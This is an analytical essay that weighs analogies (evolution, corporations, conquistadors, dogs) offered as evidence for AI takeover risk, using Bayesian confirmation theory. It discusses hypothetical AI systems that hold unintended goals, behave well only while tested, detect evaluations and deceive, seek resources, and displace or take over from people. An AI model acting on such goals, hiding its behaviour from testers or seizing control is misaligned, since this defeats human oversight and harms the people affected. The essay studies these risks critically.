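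In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017), Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that detecting the effect in diverse systems like these could confirm that real black holes radiate. They relied on *universality*, meaning that a phenomenon stays the same in systems made of quite different materials. The awkward feature of Hawking's calculation also appears in fluids, where the mathematics involves sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules. If the effect still appears in water, condensates and light, then perhaps we can make the bridging generalisation that physics at the smallest scales makes no difference to it anywhere, including in black holes.

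Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, put the argument in terms of probability. Let *M* be the claim that Hawking's theoretical framework describes real black holes well enough, and let *X* be the claim that physics at the smallest scales has no significant effect on the radiation. A successful experiment in a condensate supports the physicists' model of the condensate, which supports *X*, which supports *M*. The paper shows that without *X* to connect the two systems, the experiment does not change the probability of *M*, even though the equations match. Pooling would not help here either, because there are no separate arguments to pool unless some other physical reason connects each fluid to black holes.

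With *X* in place, the calculation is short. Once experiments have changed the probability of *X*, the new probability of *M* is:

P(*M*) = P(*M* if *X* is false) + P(*X*) × [P(*M* if *X* is true) − P(*M* if *X* is false)]

The fluid experiments can change only P(*X*), not the term in square brackets, which measures how strongly *X* bears on black holes. Since P(*X*) can't exceed 1, P(*M*) can't exceed P(*M* if *X* is true), however many experiments succeed.

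The table below starts with the probability of *X* at 50 per cent, and each new kind of analogue has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of *X*. The strong link has a gap of 80 percentage points, the same as in an example that Dardashti and colleagues plot. The other two links are invented for comparison.

| Kinds of analogue that succeed | Strong link: *M* is 90% likely if *X* is true, 10% if not | Weak link: 60% and 40% | No link: 50% and 50% |
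|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 62% | 53% | 50% |
| Two | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| Four | 84% | 59% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 60% | 50% |

The first few successes provide most of the support. Dardashti and colleagues find that if the probability of *X* starts above 50 per cent, three or four successes may be enough to get close to the ceiling. They argue that even an extraordinarily wide range of experiments would not be conclusive.

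They also prove that physicists who start out thinking *X* is more likely true than false learn more about black holes from media they understand badly. They would learn more from superfluid helium-3 than from a condensate, because they are less sure beforehand that their model of helium-3 is right. If they already have strong independent grounds for expecting the effect in one medium, seeing it there is only weak evidence for *X*. The same applies to history. If the East India Company turned to conquest entirely because of its officers' private greed, its conquests are weak evidence for a general law about organisations that control what others need.

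### Whether the target belongs in the class

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. They distinguish the claim that anything our current theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Analogue experiments can support only the first claim, because they can't show that the theory describes actual black holes, which was the original question.

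They accept that the probabilistic version assumes less, since it needs only some chance that black holes belong to the same class as the fluids. But they object to including any connection between *X* and *M*, because with one, physicists can become more and more certain that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole". In terms of the table, they think physicists can't use laboratory results to learn which column applies.

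They compare the dispute to one about consciousness. A functionalist assigns 75 per cent probability to the claim that any system with the right functional design is conscious, while a dualist assigns it 1 per cent. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. If each observation counted as evidence for the general claim, the dualist would gradually have to accept that the population of China, taken as a whole, could be conscious. The dualist could reasonably object that observing more humans doesn't address the question.

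Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical reasons in 2005 to expect universality, but these hold only under certain conditions. Crowther and colleagues point out that one condition is that a symmetry of relativity fails at very small scales, and conventional experiments suggest that it probably doesn't. They don't treat this as decisive, since other arguments for universality may exist. But it is a good example of a disanalogy that limits scope, because the fluids can all behave as expected even if black holes don't meet the condition.

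This demand does not rule out most of science, even though experiments nearly always use one thing to learn about another. *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments* (2022), a conference talk, distinguishes the objection from general scepticism about induction. To reason from an analogue to an inaccessible target, we have to assume that they are of the same type, and that assumption needs its own support. Physicists have plenty of support for it when they squeeze and heat small samples of iron to learn how iron conducts heat in the Earth's core.

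Crowther and colleagues seem right that laboratory analogues can't establish the link to black holes, but they go too far in concluding that such experiments give no confirmation at all. Someone who thinks there is a modest chance that universality extends to black holes, and that this would make radiation more likely, should raise the probability of radiation slightly when a new kind of analogue succeeds. Crowther and colleagues accept that this follows, but reject the starting assumption. Yet giving the link a probability of exactly zero is also a strong claim about black holes, made without observing one.

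Evolution, corporations and dogs can therefore make a general pattern more believable, but evidence about how far that pattern extends has to come from AI systems. AI researchers are better off than astrophysicists here because they can train AI systems, reward them and examine the results, although these systems may differ from superhuman ones in ways that matter.

### Old facts and several sources

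The philosopher Paul Bartha raises a further difficulty for multiplying ratios. His *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022) describes analogical reasoning as drawing on "one or more source domains", which give varying degrees of support to a conjecture about the target, so several analogies could count together. But Dardashti and colleagues report that he had argued earlier that analogies can't confirm a hypothesis in the probabilistic sense at all. The facts about the source are normally known beforehand, so a person's probabilities should already reflect them. On this view, an analogy can only show that a conclusion is plausible, meaning that it deserves a starting probability high enough to take seriously.

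Dardashti and colleagues think analogue experiments avoid this objection, because Steinhauer's measurement gave physicists new evidence. The AI analogies don't avoid it so easily, because contraception and the East India Company were well known long before anyone used them to argue about AI. If someone had them in mind when setting the probability of unintended aims at 20 per cent, multiplying the odds again for each analogy would count the same facts twice. Someone who had never considered the Company in relation to AI could reasonably revise their estimate once, on hearing about it.

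New experiments on how dogs or AI systems respond to reward would both provide new evidence. Drawing conclusions about AI from the dog experiment would still require an inference from dogs to AI, whereas the AI experiment would require only a much smaller inference, from present AI systems to more capable ones.

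## Evolution, corporations, colonization and animal training: what each supports

Several analogies can strengthen one another only if they support the same claim. The four AI comparisons support rather different claims, though this is easy to miss when each is summarized in one sentence.

### Evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but hardly any human wants to spread their genes for its own sake. The essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* offers a good test of this, since people who cared about genetic success would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

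Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that it scores better on some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares this process to natural selection. It calls the training process the *base optimizer* and the measure the *base objective*. The trained network may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well by some internal standard. If so, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and its standard is its *mesa-objective*. In the analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and a human brain is a mesa-optimizer.

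The mesa-objective comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training keeps whatever objective produced good scores, and more than one can do that. In one of the paper's examples, a system earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward during training, so the difference shows only when the system enters a maze with blue doors.

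In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also uses evolution to predict that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread to fields it never trained in, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving as rocket engineers. He doesn't expect its good behaviour to spread with them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky add that the resulting aims would be hard to predict. Aliens who understood human taste buds might guess that we'd like something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream.

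Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the evolution analogy treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment, when people use the finished system. Each person's brain starts fresh and learns from its own surroundings throughout life. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two training runs of roughly the same design, and a difference between them doesn't show that one trained system will change its behaviour when its inputs change.

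*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives the best reply. It accepts much of Pope's criticism and replaces evolution with a better source for the analogy, an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago and wanted people to spread their genes. She couldn't make them want that directly, so she gave them pain, hunger and a taste for sugar, checked that the design worked in Africa, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds video games, ice cream and birth control. Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime stands for AI training, so the story doesn't depend on treating modern people as Stone Age people released into the modern world. But Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. Ev is also fictional, and the story's only evidence is still how humans turned out.

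This repair doesn't answer a different objection. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, evolution produces a design for a body, not a finished brain. It's hard to see how any set of genes could ensure that an adult, whatever their upbringing, wants something as abstract as genetic success. AI training adjusts the "brain" itself, so evolution's failure at a much harder task is only weak evidence about training.

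### Corporations

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, has suggested corporations as a comparison because they consist of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want. An employee of a soft drinks company may dislike selling sugar to children but do it anyway because it is their job. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a harsher version of the comparison in 2017. He had found it odd that people imagined an AI clever enough to solve any problem but unable to ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations already behave that way.

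In this analogy, the company stands for the AI system, and its profit target stands for the measure the system learned to maximise. The conclusion is that a system can do serious harm while pursuing an aim that nobody inside it holds.

It is hard to find a clear example of an organisation drifting towards an aim that its directors never chose. The East India Company's rule in India owed a great deal to Robert Clive, who plotted with Mir Jafar, the commander of the Bengal ruler's army, and won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 after much of that army changed sides. The Company gained £2.5 million from the victory and later won the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Nick Robins's history of the Company, Clive had been told to stay out of local politics, so the conquest might be an example of such drift. But Clive personally made £234,000, so it might equally show an employee doing what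 he wanted a long way from his employers.

Unlike AI systems, corporations are slow and made of people. Almost everything a company does has to go through someone who has a conscience or at least fears punishment. Staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and courts can send directors to prison. An AI system might act much faster and without any such person involved.

Defenders reply that if organisations cause harm even though their parts can object, an AI system whose parts can't object should cause more. This holds as long as people mainly restrain organisations, but they also supply much of the motive. Clive wanted to be rich, and executives want their bonuses. An AI system might lack both the conscience and the greed, and we can't learn from the history of corporations which absence would matter more.

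### Colonial conquest

Hernán Cortés began his invasion of Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, collected these cases to answer people who believed that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He concluded that a small force can sometimes succeed with modest advantages in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubted that technology alone was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered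 Mexico. For AI, Kokotajlo suggested picturing people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers then turning out to be in charge.

Critics answered that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that even in the Americas it could explain only part of the result. If a force conquers a society 10,000 times its size after an epidemic has cut that society's strength by 90 per cent, it has still overcome a 1,000-to-1 disadvantage. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics, thought that losing nine people in ten would reduce a society's strength by much more than 90 per cent, because the chain of command would collapse. If the loss of strength were 99.9 per cent, the disadvantage would be only 10 to 1, and the conquest would be far less surprising.

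Allies pose a similar problem. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, so one could describe the fall of Tenochtitlan as a local revolt that left a few foreigners in power. Kokotajlo counts this as support for his view, since winning those allies took diplomatic skill. That seems fair, but it also means that the method depends on a divided society. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped the limit after reading three long histories. In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he likewise reported that his reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

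A technological gap certainly isn't sufficient. Japan was far behind the Western powers in the 1850s, and none of them conquered it.

### Animal training

Cotra has also compared AI development to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an image she took from an art podcast. The animal may be charming and well raised, but as an adult it could still tear somebody's face off. The cub corresponds to an AI system that behaves well while it is weak. The lesson is that good behaviour during training doesn't show how the system will behave once it is strong enough to do otherwise.

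A chimpanzee inherits its capacity for violence from its ancestors, and a kind upbringing doesn't remove it. An AI system has no wild ancestors, but it learns from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train it to be helpful, and language models can imitate unpleasant characters from that writing. Some tendencies from that writing may therefore remain after the later training, but they would be much more human than a chimpanzee's.

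Dogs are a counterexample. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies, so they changed the species, not just one animal's upbringing. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Seeing human faces also triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

AI training resembles breeding in that it changes the system itself and lets developers choose what to reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection and points to a more tentative conclusion. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the whole current range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, he thinks this might hold far beyond current human abilities.

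The main weakness of the dog comparison is that no dog has ever been cleverer than its owner. Dogs depend on people for food and shelter, and breeders could discard an aggressive animal before it did much damage. Nobody knows what a friendly species would do if it no longer needed us. (A dog clever enough to run the world might decide that it could design a better owner.)

### Four different claims

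People who use these analogies to argue that AI is dangerous usually have at least one of four claims in mind: training gives systems goals their makers didn't intend, good behaviour under supervision doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, capable agents seek resources and influence, and a large gap in capability lets one party displace another.

In the table, "supported" means that the source contains an instance of the claim, "opposed" that it contains a counterexample, and "silent" that it contains neither. The marks don't show whether the claim carries over to AI. Animal training has two rows because tamed animals and domestic dogs support different conclusions.

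| Source | Training yields unintended goals | Good behaviour under supervision may not last | Capable agents seek resources and influence | A capability gap lets one party displace another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | **Supported.** Selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception. | **Silent.** Nobody supervised early humans, and modern people aren't early humans let loose. | **Supported.** Selection often favours creatures that compete for food, mates and rank. | **Silent.** The analogy concerns how human abilities arose, not what humans did with them. |
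| Corporations | **Silent.** Nobody trains a company as developers train a network, and profit is usually what its owners wanted. | **Supported.** Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut pollution during official tests but not on the road. | **Supported.** The East India Company acquired an army and tax revenue. | **Opposed.** Large firms can do far more than any one person, yet people still tax, regulate and close them. |
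| Colonial conquest | **Silent.** The conquistadors wanted wealth before they sailed. | **Supported.** Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and then took its ruler prisoner. | **Supported.** Expeditions seized gold, land and labour. | **Supported.** Small forces took over large empires, with help from allies and, in the Americas, disease. |
| Tamed wild animals | **Silent.** A chimpanzee's aggression is older than its training. | **Supported.** An animal that has been gentle for years may maul its keeper. | **Silent.** An attack doesn't gain the animal any lasting influence. | **Silent.** The keeper is the more capable party, so the gap runs the other way. |
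| Domestic dogs | **Opposed.** Breeders selected for friendliness and largely got it. | **Supported.** A dog may leave food alone only while its owner is watching. | **Silent.** Dogs want food and company but don't plan to gain influence. | **Silent.** Dogs have never been more capable than people. |

Some of these marks are debatable. Soares would probably say that evolution supports the second claim, since human behaviour served reproduction better in the ancestral world than it does now, but the table follows Pope and leaves it unmarked. The story of Ev would support the claim if it had happened, because she tested her design and then left.

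The "opposed" mark for corporations is also debatable. People restrain big companies mostly through governments, which are big organisations themselves. The analogy may therefore show only that one large organisation can restrain another. That wouldn't help much if advanced AI systems outmatched governments as well.

Evolution and conquest support a weaker claim about power-seeking than the argument about AI requires. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, explains that we might expect even alien life to want dominance and power, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. Optimists reply that AI systems don't come from that process. But the usual argument about AI is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, so systems with quite different aims would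 all seek them, even without an inherited hunger for power.

The conquistadors are poor evidence for that argument, because they came for wealth in the first place. Revolutionaries are a better source. The Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 wanted very different societies, and all of them tried to control the army, the courts and the press. (They were still all human beings, with whatever taste for power humans have.)

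Evolution's "silent" mark in the last column doesn't apply to humans displacing other species, which is a different comparison with the same name. A short wiki page, *Evolution*, lists several uses of hominid evolution in discussions of AI, including the difference between chimpanzee and human intelligence, the plausibility of building general intelligence, and the gap between genetic fitness and what people value. Each use depends on different facts, so a critic can refute one without affecting the others.

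Besides the argument about unintended goals, Pope's essay discusses whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities did. He estimates that a brain makes at least 1.2 billion small learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, everything an individual learns dies with it. Humans can pass some of their learning on through culture, and if only a ten-thousandth of it survives, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that this explains the human jump, and that AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. He may well be right, but his argument has no bearing on whether a system trained to find doors learns to find red things.

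### Premises that need each other

No column in the table has support from every row. The first and last columns each have one case in favour and one against. The second has the most support, though its "supervision" covers cases as different as emissions regulators, Aztec hosts, zookeepers and dog owners.

The four claims also fit together in a particular way. Someone who fears an AI takeover might argue as follows:

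1. Training will give an advanced AI system aims that its makers didn't intend.
2. Its makers won't find out in time, because it will behave well while they are testing it.
3. It will seek resources and influence in order to achieve those aims.
4. It will be so much more capable than people that it can displace them.

These are successive premises of one argument, which needs all of them. Evolution mainly supports the first, and colonial conquest the fourth. If evolution is a good guide and conquest is a bad one, we might get AI systems with odd aims that people can easily switch off. If conquest is a good guide and evolution is a bad one, we might get extremely capable systems that do what their makers want.

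Two analogies *corroborate* each other when both raise the probability of the same claim, but not when they support successive premises of an argument. Suppose an argument has four premises, with invented probabilities of 60, 70, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. The whole argument then has about a 15 per cent chance of being sound. If the history of the conquistadors convinces somebody to raise the last figure to 80 per cent, the total rises to about 24 per cent. But if that person doubts the first premise, which concerns training, and gives it only 10 per cent, the same history raises the total from about 2 per cent to 4, and even certainty about the fourth premise would leave it below 5.

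A defender who loses the argument about evolution therefore can't fall back on the other three analogies, because evolution is the only source in the table that supports the first claim, which the argument needs as a premise. The only other entry in that column is for dogs, and it counts against the claim.

Experiments on AI systems might fill that gap, and they would be more direct evidence than any of these sources. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this point by comparison with war casualties. It's reasonable to use the history of warfare to guess how many people will die in the next war, but absurd to estimate the casualties of a current war that way when there are reports from the war itself.

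The table does show some real corroboration, but it is narrower. The East India Company and the conquistadors both support the third claim. Evolution supports the first claim and dog breeding counts against it, so they partly cancel out. If one doubles the odds of the claim and the other halves them, and neither depends on the other, the odds end up where they started. Someone who cites evolution but leaves out dog breeding will think the first claim much stronger than someone who considers both.

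The argument can also reach a similar conclusion without its first premise. In Kokotajlo's version, AI advisers might begin by faithfully helping one group defeat the rest. That would be a disaster for everyone else even if the advisers had exactly the aims their makers intended. The analogy with conquest would be relevant to that danger, but the analogy with evolution wouldn't. This is a second argument with its own premises, though, and evidence for it doesn't make the first one more likely to be sound.

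### What counts as a goal

The sources would agree more if the corporation's drift counted as an "unintended goal". Whether it should count depends on what a goal is, and the word means quite different things in the four comparisons.

Hubinger and colleagues separate a system's purpose, which is what some process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. In their example, people designed a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, so that is its purpose, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do it. They also define a *behavioural objective* as whatever aim a system's behaviour appears to serve. On a loose enough reading, even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

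When people speak of evolution's "goal", they mean a selection criterion that nothing in nature holds as an aim. The goals of the humans it produced are desires in their brains. A corporation's goal may be the purpose in its charter, the profits its shareholders want or simply a pattern in its behavior. The idea that no member holds the goal makes most sense if it is only a pattern. Cortés had plans he could have described. A chimpanzee that attacks its keeper may be frightened or angry and have no further aim.

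The claim that training will yield unintended goals can therefore be nearly trivial or quite bold, depending on what counts as a goal. If any pattern of behaviour counts, then every program with a fault has an unintended goal. A spelling checker that keeps changing a surname to a common word would have one, but nobody expects it to acquire money or resist deletion.

The third premise of the takeover argument needs a strict sense of "goal". A system will gather resources as a means to an end only if it can represent a goal and choose plans to achieve it, which makes it roughly a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Humans are good evidence that selection can produce such a system. Corporations are weaker evidence because their planning is done by humans, whom selection had already produced. Using a loose sense of "goal" to establish the first premise and the strict sense in the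 third is equivocation.

### What counts as control

The meaning of "losing control" varies just as much. When a chimpanzee attacks its keeper, the keeper loses control of it. This is terrible for the keeper, but other people can sedate the animal and reopen the zoo. The Inca lost control far more completely. Pizarro captured their emperor, and the Spanish then took over the institutions that had held the empire together.

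Corporations show a third kind of loss, in which the people formally in charge keep their powers but find that they can't use them. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his team. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. The board lost control without any attack or conquest, because so many people depended on Altman that removing him was harder than keeping him.

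An AI system might cause an accident that people quickly contain, become too useful for anyone to switch off, or take over. But evidence that the first could happen isn't evidence that a takeover could. Somebody who hears about the chimpanzee, the boardroom and the Inca together may think that three sources support the claim that people will lose control of AI, when each supports a different claim because "lose control" means something different in each case.

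"Supervision" also covers two different problems, which affects the column where the sources seem to agree most. Volkswagen's software detected the test and deliberately behaved differently. The dog that steals food may also have learned to notice when its owner is watching. A chimpanzee that grows up and mauls someone needn't have hidden anything. It may have grown stronger or met a new situation, as the maze system did with the blue doors. Developers can look for the second problem by testing a system under more varied conditions. Such testing is much less reassuring about the first problem, because a system that recognises tests could pass the new ones too.

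### Agreement bought by vagueness

You can always find a conclusion that every analogy supports by making it vague enough. Here it might be that powerful things people create or encounter can act in ways those people don't want. Conquistadors, companies, chimpanzees and disobedient dogs all fit easily. Evolution arguably has to be stretched to fit, since nobody wanted anything from it, but a sympathetic reader would accept it.

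The claim that AI systems can act in unwanted ways is too broad to be very informative, since it is also true of cars, medicines and the weather. Almost everyone already accepts it. If someone gives it a 98 per cent probability to begin with, four analogies can add very little.

Accepting the vague claim also does almost nothing for the specific one. An AI takeover would be one way for a powerful thing to act against people's wishes, so if the specific claim is true, the vague one must be true as well. When one claim implies another in this way, learning that the implied claim is certainly true changes the probabilities like this:

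new probability of the specific claim = old probability of the specific claim ÷ old probability of the vague claim

Suppose somebody gives a takeover a 20 per cent chance and the vague claim a 98 per cent chance. If all four analogies support the vague claim and make that person certain of it, their estimate of the chance of a takeover, which is what people argue about, rises only to 20 ÷ 0.98, or about 20.4 per cent.

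Hubinger and colleagues are careful not to claim too much from evolution. In a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to live up to intense scrutiny. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts evolution as evidence that a selected thing's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, but rejects anything stronger. One good case is enough to show that such a mismatch is possible, so that conclusion doesn't need the other three analogies. Showing that a mismatch is likely requires knowing how often selection and training go wrong, and a handful of striking cases doesn't give a frequency.

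A conclusion of moderate strength may be more useful. Evolution and animal training both fit the generalisation that rewarding a behaviour only partly determines the motive behind it. Ancestral humans who enjoyed sex might have left about as many children as those who wanted descendants, and an obedient dog earns the same rewards as a merely cautious one. This generalisation is specific enough to be wrong, and it could apply to AI training. But it doesn't imply that the resulting motive will be harmful, since training can also produce friendly dogs. The analogies with corporations and conquistadors add little support for it.

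The vague version, "AI could get out of hand", also gives people little idea of what to do, because it is compatible with many responses, including doing very little. If the danger lies in the first premise, developers should change how they train AI systems. If it lies in the second, they need better tests. If it lies in the third, limits on what a system can own or access would help more. Someone mainly worried about the fourth might want to stop building more capable systems.

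## Independence, and what agreement is worth when errors are shared

When several analogies support the same claim about AI, and the claim is specific enough to be worth arguing about, the value of their agreement depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. A difference in subject matter, which defenders often cite, isn't enough to justify multiplying the analogies' likelihood ratios. Evolution belongs to biology, corporations to law and economics, the fall of Tenochtitlan to military history, and dog training to psychology, but analogies to them could still share an error.

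### Two kinds of independence

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) distinguishes two kinds of independence that philosophers often treat as one. Lines of evidence have *ontic independence* if they rest on different materials, theories or assumptions. A light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent because they form images by different physical processes. Lines of evidence have *conditional independence* if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result gives us no further information about another. The eyewitnesses' reports of the van accident were independent in this sense, unlike those of the newspaper readers.

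Ontic independence depends only on the methods, whereas conditional independence also depends on the hypothesis they are used to test. If a street lamp makes white vans look blue, two witnesses who see a van under it are not conditionally independent about its colour, but they may well be about whether it stopped.

Call the hypothesis *H* and the two pieces of evidence *E*₁ and *E*₂. Conditional independence requires two equations:

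P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ if *H* is true) = P(*E*₁ if *H* is true) × P(*E*₂ if *H* is true)

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ if *H* is false) = P(*E*₁ if *H* is false) × P(*E*₂ if *H* is false)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the rule for combining evidence:

joint likelihood ratio = likelihood ratio of *E*₁ × likelihood ratio of *E*₂

If both ratios are above 1, their product is larger than either, so two pieces of evidence support *H* more than one does.

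The second equation is the more likely of the two to fail for AI analogies. Evolution may seem to support a conclusion about AI that is false. If dog training is then more likely to seem to support it too, the two analogies will agree on a false conclusion more often than the equation implies, and anyone who multiplies the analogies' ratios will probably overestimate the strength of the evidence.

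No two methods are completely separate, and Stegenga and Menon don't require them to be. Scientists who use different optical instruments may all rely on wave optics, but wave optics is too well established for this to be a concern. A shared assumption is a problem when it has a real chance of being false. All four AI analogies assume that historians and biologists have their basic facts right, which is fairly safe. Assuming that AI systems resemble living creatures in some particular respect is much less safe.

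Conditional independence guarantees that a second piece of supporting evidence adds something, but it may add very little. It's also hard to know when conditional independence holds, because we'd have to know how often the methods agree when the hypothesis is true and how often they agree when it is false.

### An organelle that wasn't there

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria. Fitz-James called it the *mesosome* and argued in 1960 that it was an organelle, a working part of the cell, in many species. He had preserved bacteria by several techniques and seen mesosomes under both light and electron microscopes, and he reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists then purified mesosomes from several species, and in the 1970s researchers were still trying to find out what mesosomes did.

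Most scientists now think that mesosomes are artefacts of how the bacteria were prepared. They changed their minds partly because of new ways of preserving the cells. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James's methods all relied on the same technique for preparing samples. If the preparation creates a structure, a light microscope and an electron microscope will both show it, even though they work by different physics. This is illusory robustness, for which Wimsatt introduced the term *pseudorobustness*.

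The agreement was also less complete than it looked. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that researchers cited matching results as support but explained away conflicting ones by pointing to differences in experimental set-up.

The microscopes were independent, but the procedures shared a preparation step. With an analogy, the procedure includes the transfer to AI. The facts about contraception and the facts about Cortés come from separate archives and sciences, but if both arguments need the same premise to apply those facts to AI, they share a step in the same way.

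A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones was DNA, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight, how it absorbed ultraviolet light, and the effects of enzymes that destroy protein or DNA. Critics replied that the samples could contain up to 5 per cent protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and that this protein might have caused the change. All six kinds of evidence depended on the same method of purifying the substance, so their agreement couldn't settle the matter. The critics were right about this, but the substance was DNA. Likewise, finding a shared assumption behind the AI analogies weakens the argument based on them without showing that advanced AI is safe.

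### When two clues support less than one

Even with no shared step, two clues that each support a hypothesis can count against it together. Stegenga and Menon invent a murder case to show how. Half of the suspects live in La Jolla, a neighbourhood of San Diego. The detective finds a blond hair that must be the murderer's and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. With 20 suspects, their percentages give these numbers:

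| Suspects | Blond and type A | Blond only | Type A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From La Jolla | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| From elsewhere | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ten suspects are blond, and six of those live in La Jolla, so the hair alone raises the probability that the murderer lives in La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. The blood alone raises it by the same amount. But six suspects have both features, and only two of those live in La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 per cent.

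Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying them gives 2.25, which would put the probability at 69 per cent, whereas the true joint ratio is 0.5. The laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing important in common. The dependence is in the suspects, since outside La Jolla blond hair and type A blood always occur together. (The paper suggests that a local gang might choose its members by hair colour and blood type.)

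Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common. One could also object that the clues aren't ontically independent, given how the two features are related among these suspects. They reply that if ontic independence has to take such details into account, it becomes much more like conditional independence. This seems right, since the detective has to look at the suspects as well as the laboratory equipment to know whether the second clue helps.

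### When repeating a test beats varying it

Most people would rather have two different tests than the same test twice. The *variety-of-evidence thesis*, as philosophers call it, says that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. This is the main reason to use analogies from unrelated fields.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it works like a rigged coin and gives a positive report with probability *a*, whether or not there is anything to detect. Two positive reports from separate instruments confirm more than two from the same instrument only if

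(1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) < ½

Suppose *r* and *a* are both 0.2 and the instruments test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is false, only a broken instrument can give a positive report, and the probability of one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a positive report is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36. Two positive reports from separate instruments therefore have a joint likelihood ratio of (0.36 ÷ 0.16)², or about 5.1. Two positive reports from the same instrument have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false, so the ratio is about 7.3.

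In this example, a broken instrument rarely gives two positive reports in a row, so an instrument that does is probably working. That gain in trust outweighs the loss of independence. But if *r* and *a* are both 0.5, separate instruments are better, with a ratio of 9 compared with 5 for a single instrument.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty sources of evidence in science seldom give random results, as coin tosses do. If an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment twice from the same data, the computer gives the same answer twice, even if the data are useless for the question. In 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Other physicists suspected an unknown bias, so repeating the identical experiment would hardly have reassured them.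 The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

Claveau therefore replaced the coin with a fixed bias towards yes or no. If two sources share their bias completely, the second report adds nothing. In this model, fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than fully dependent ones. When he allowed for partial independence, a little more independence still reduced confirmation in some cases, but only if each source had less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable.

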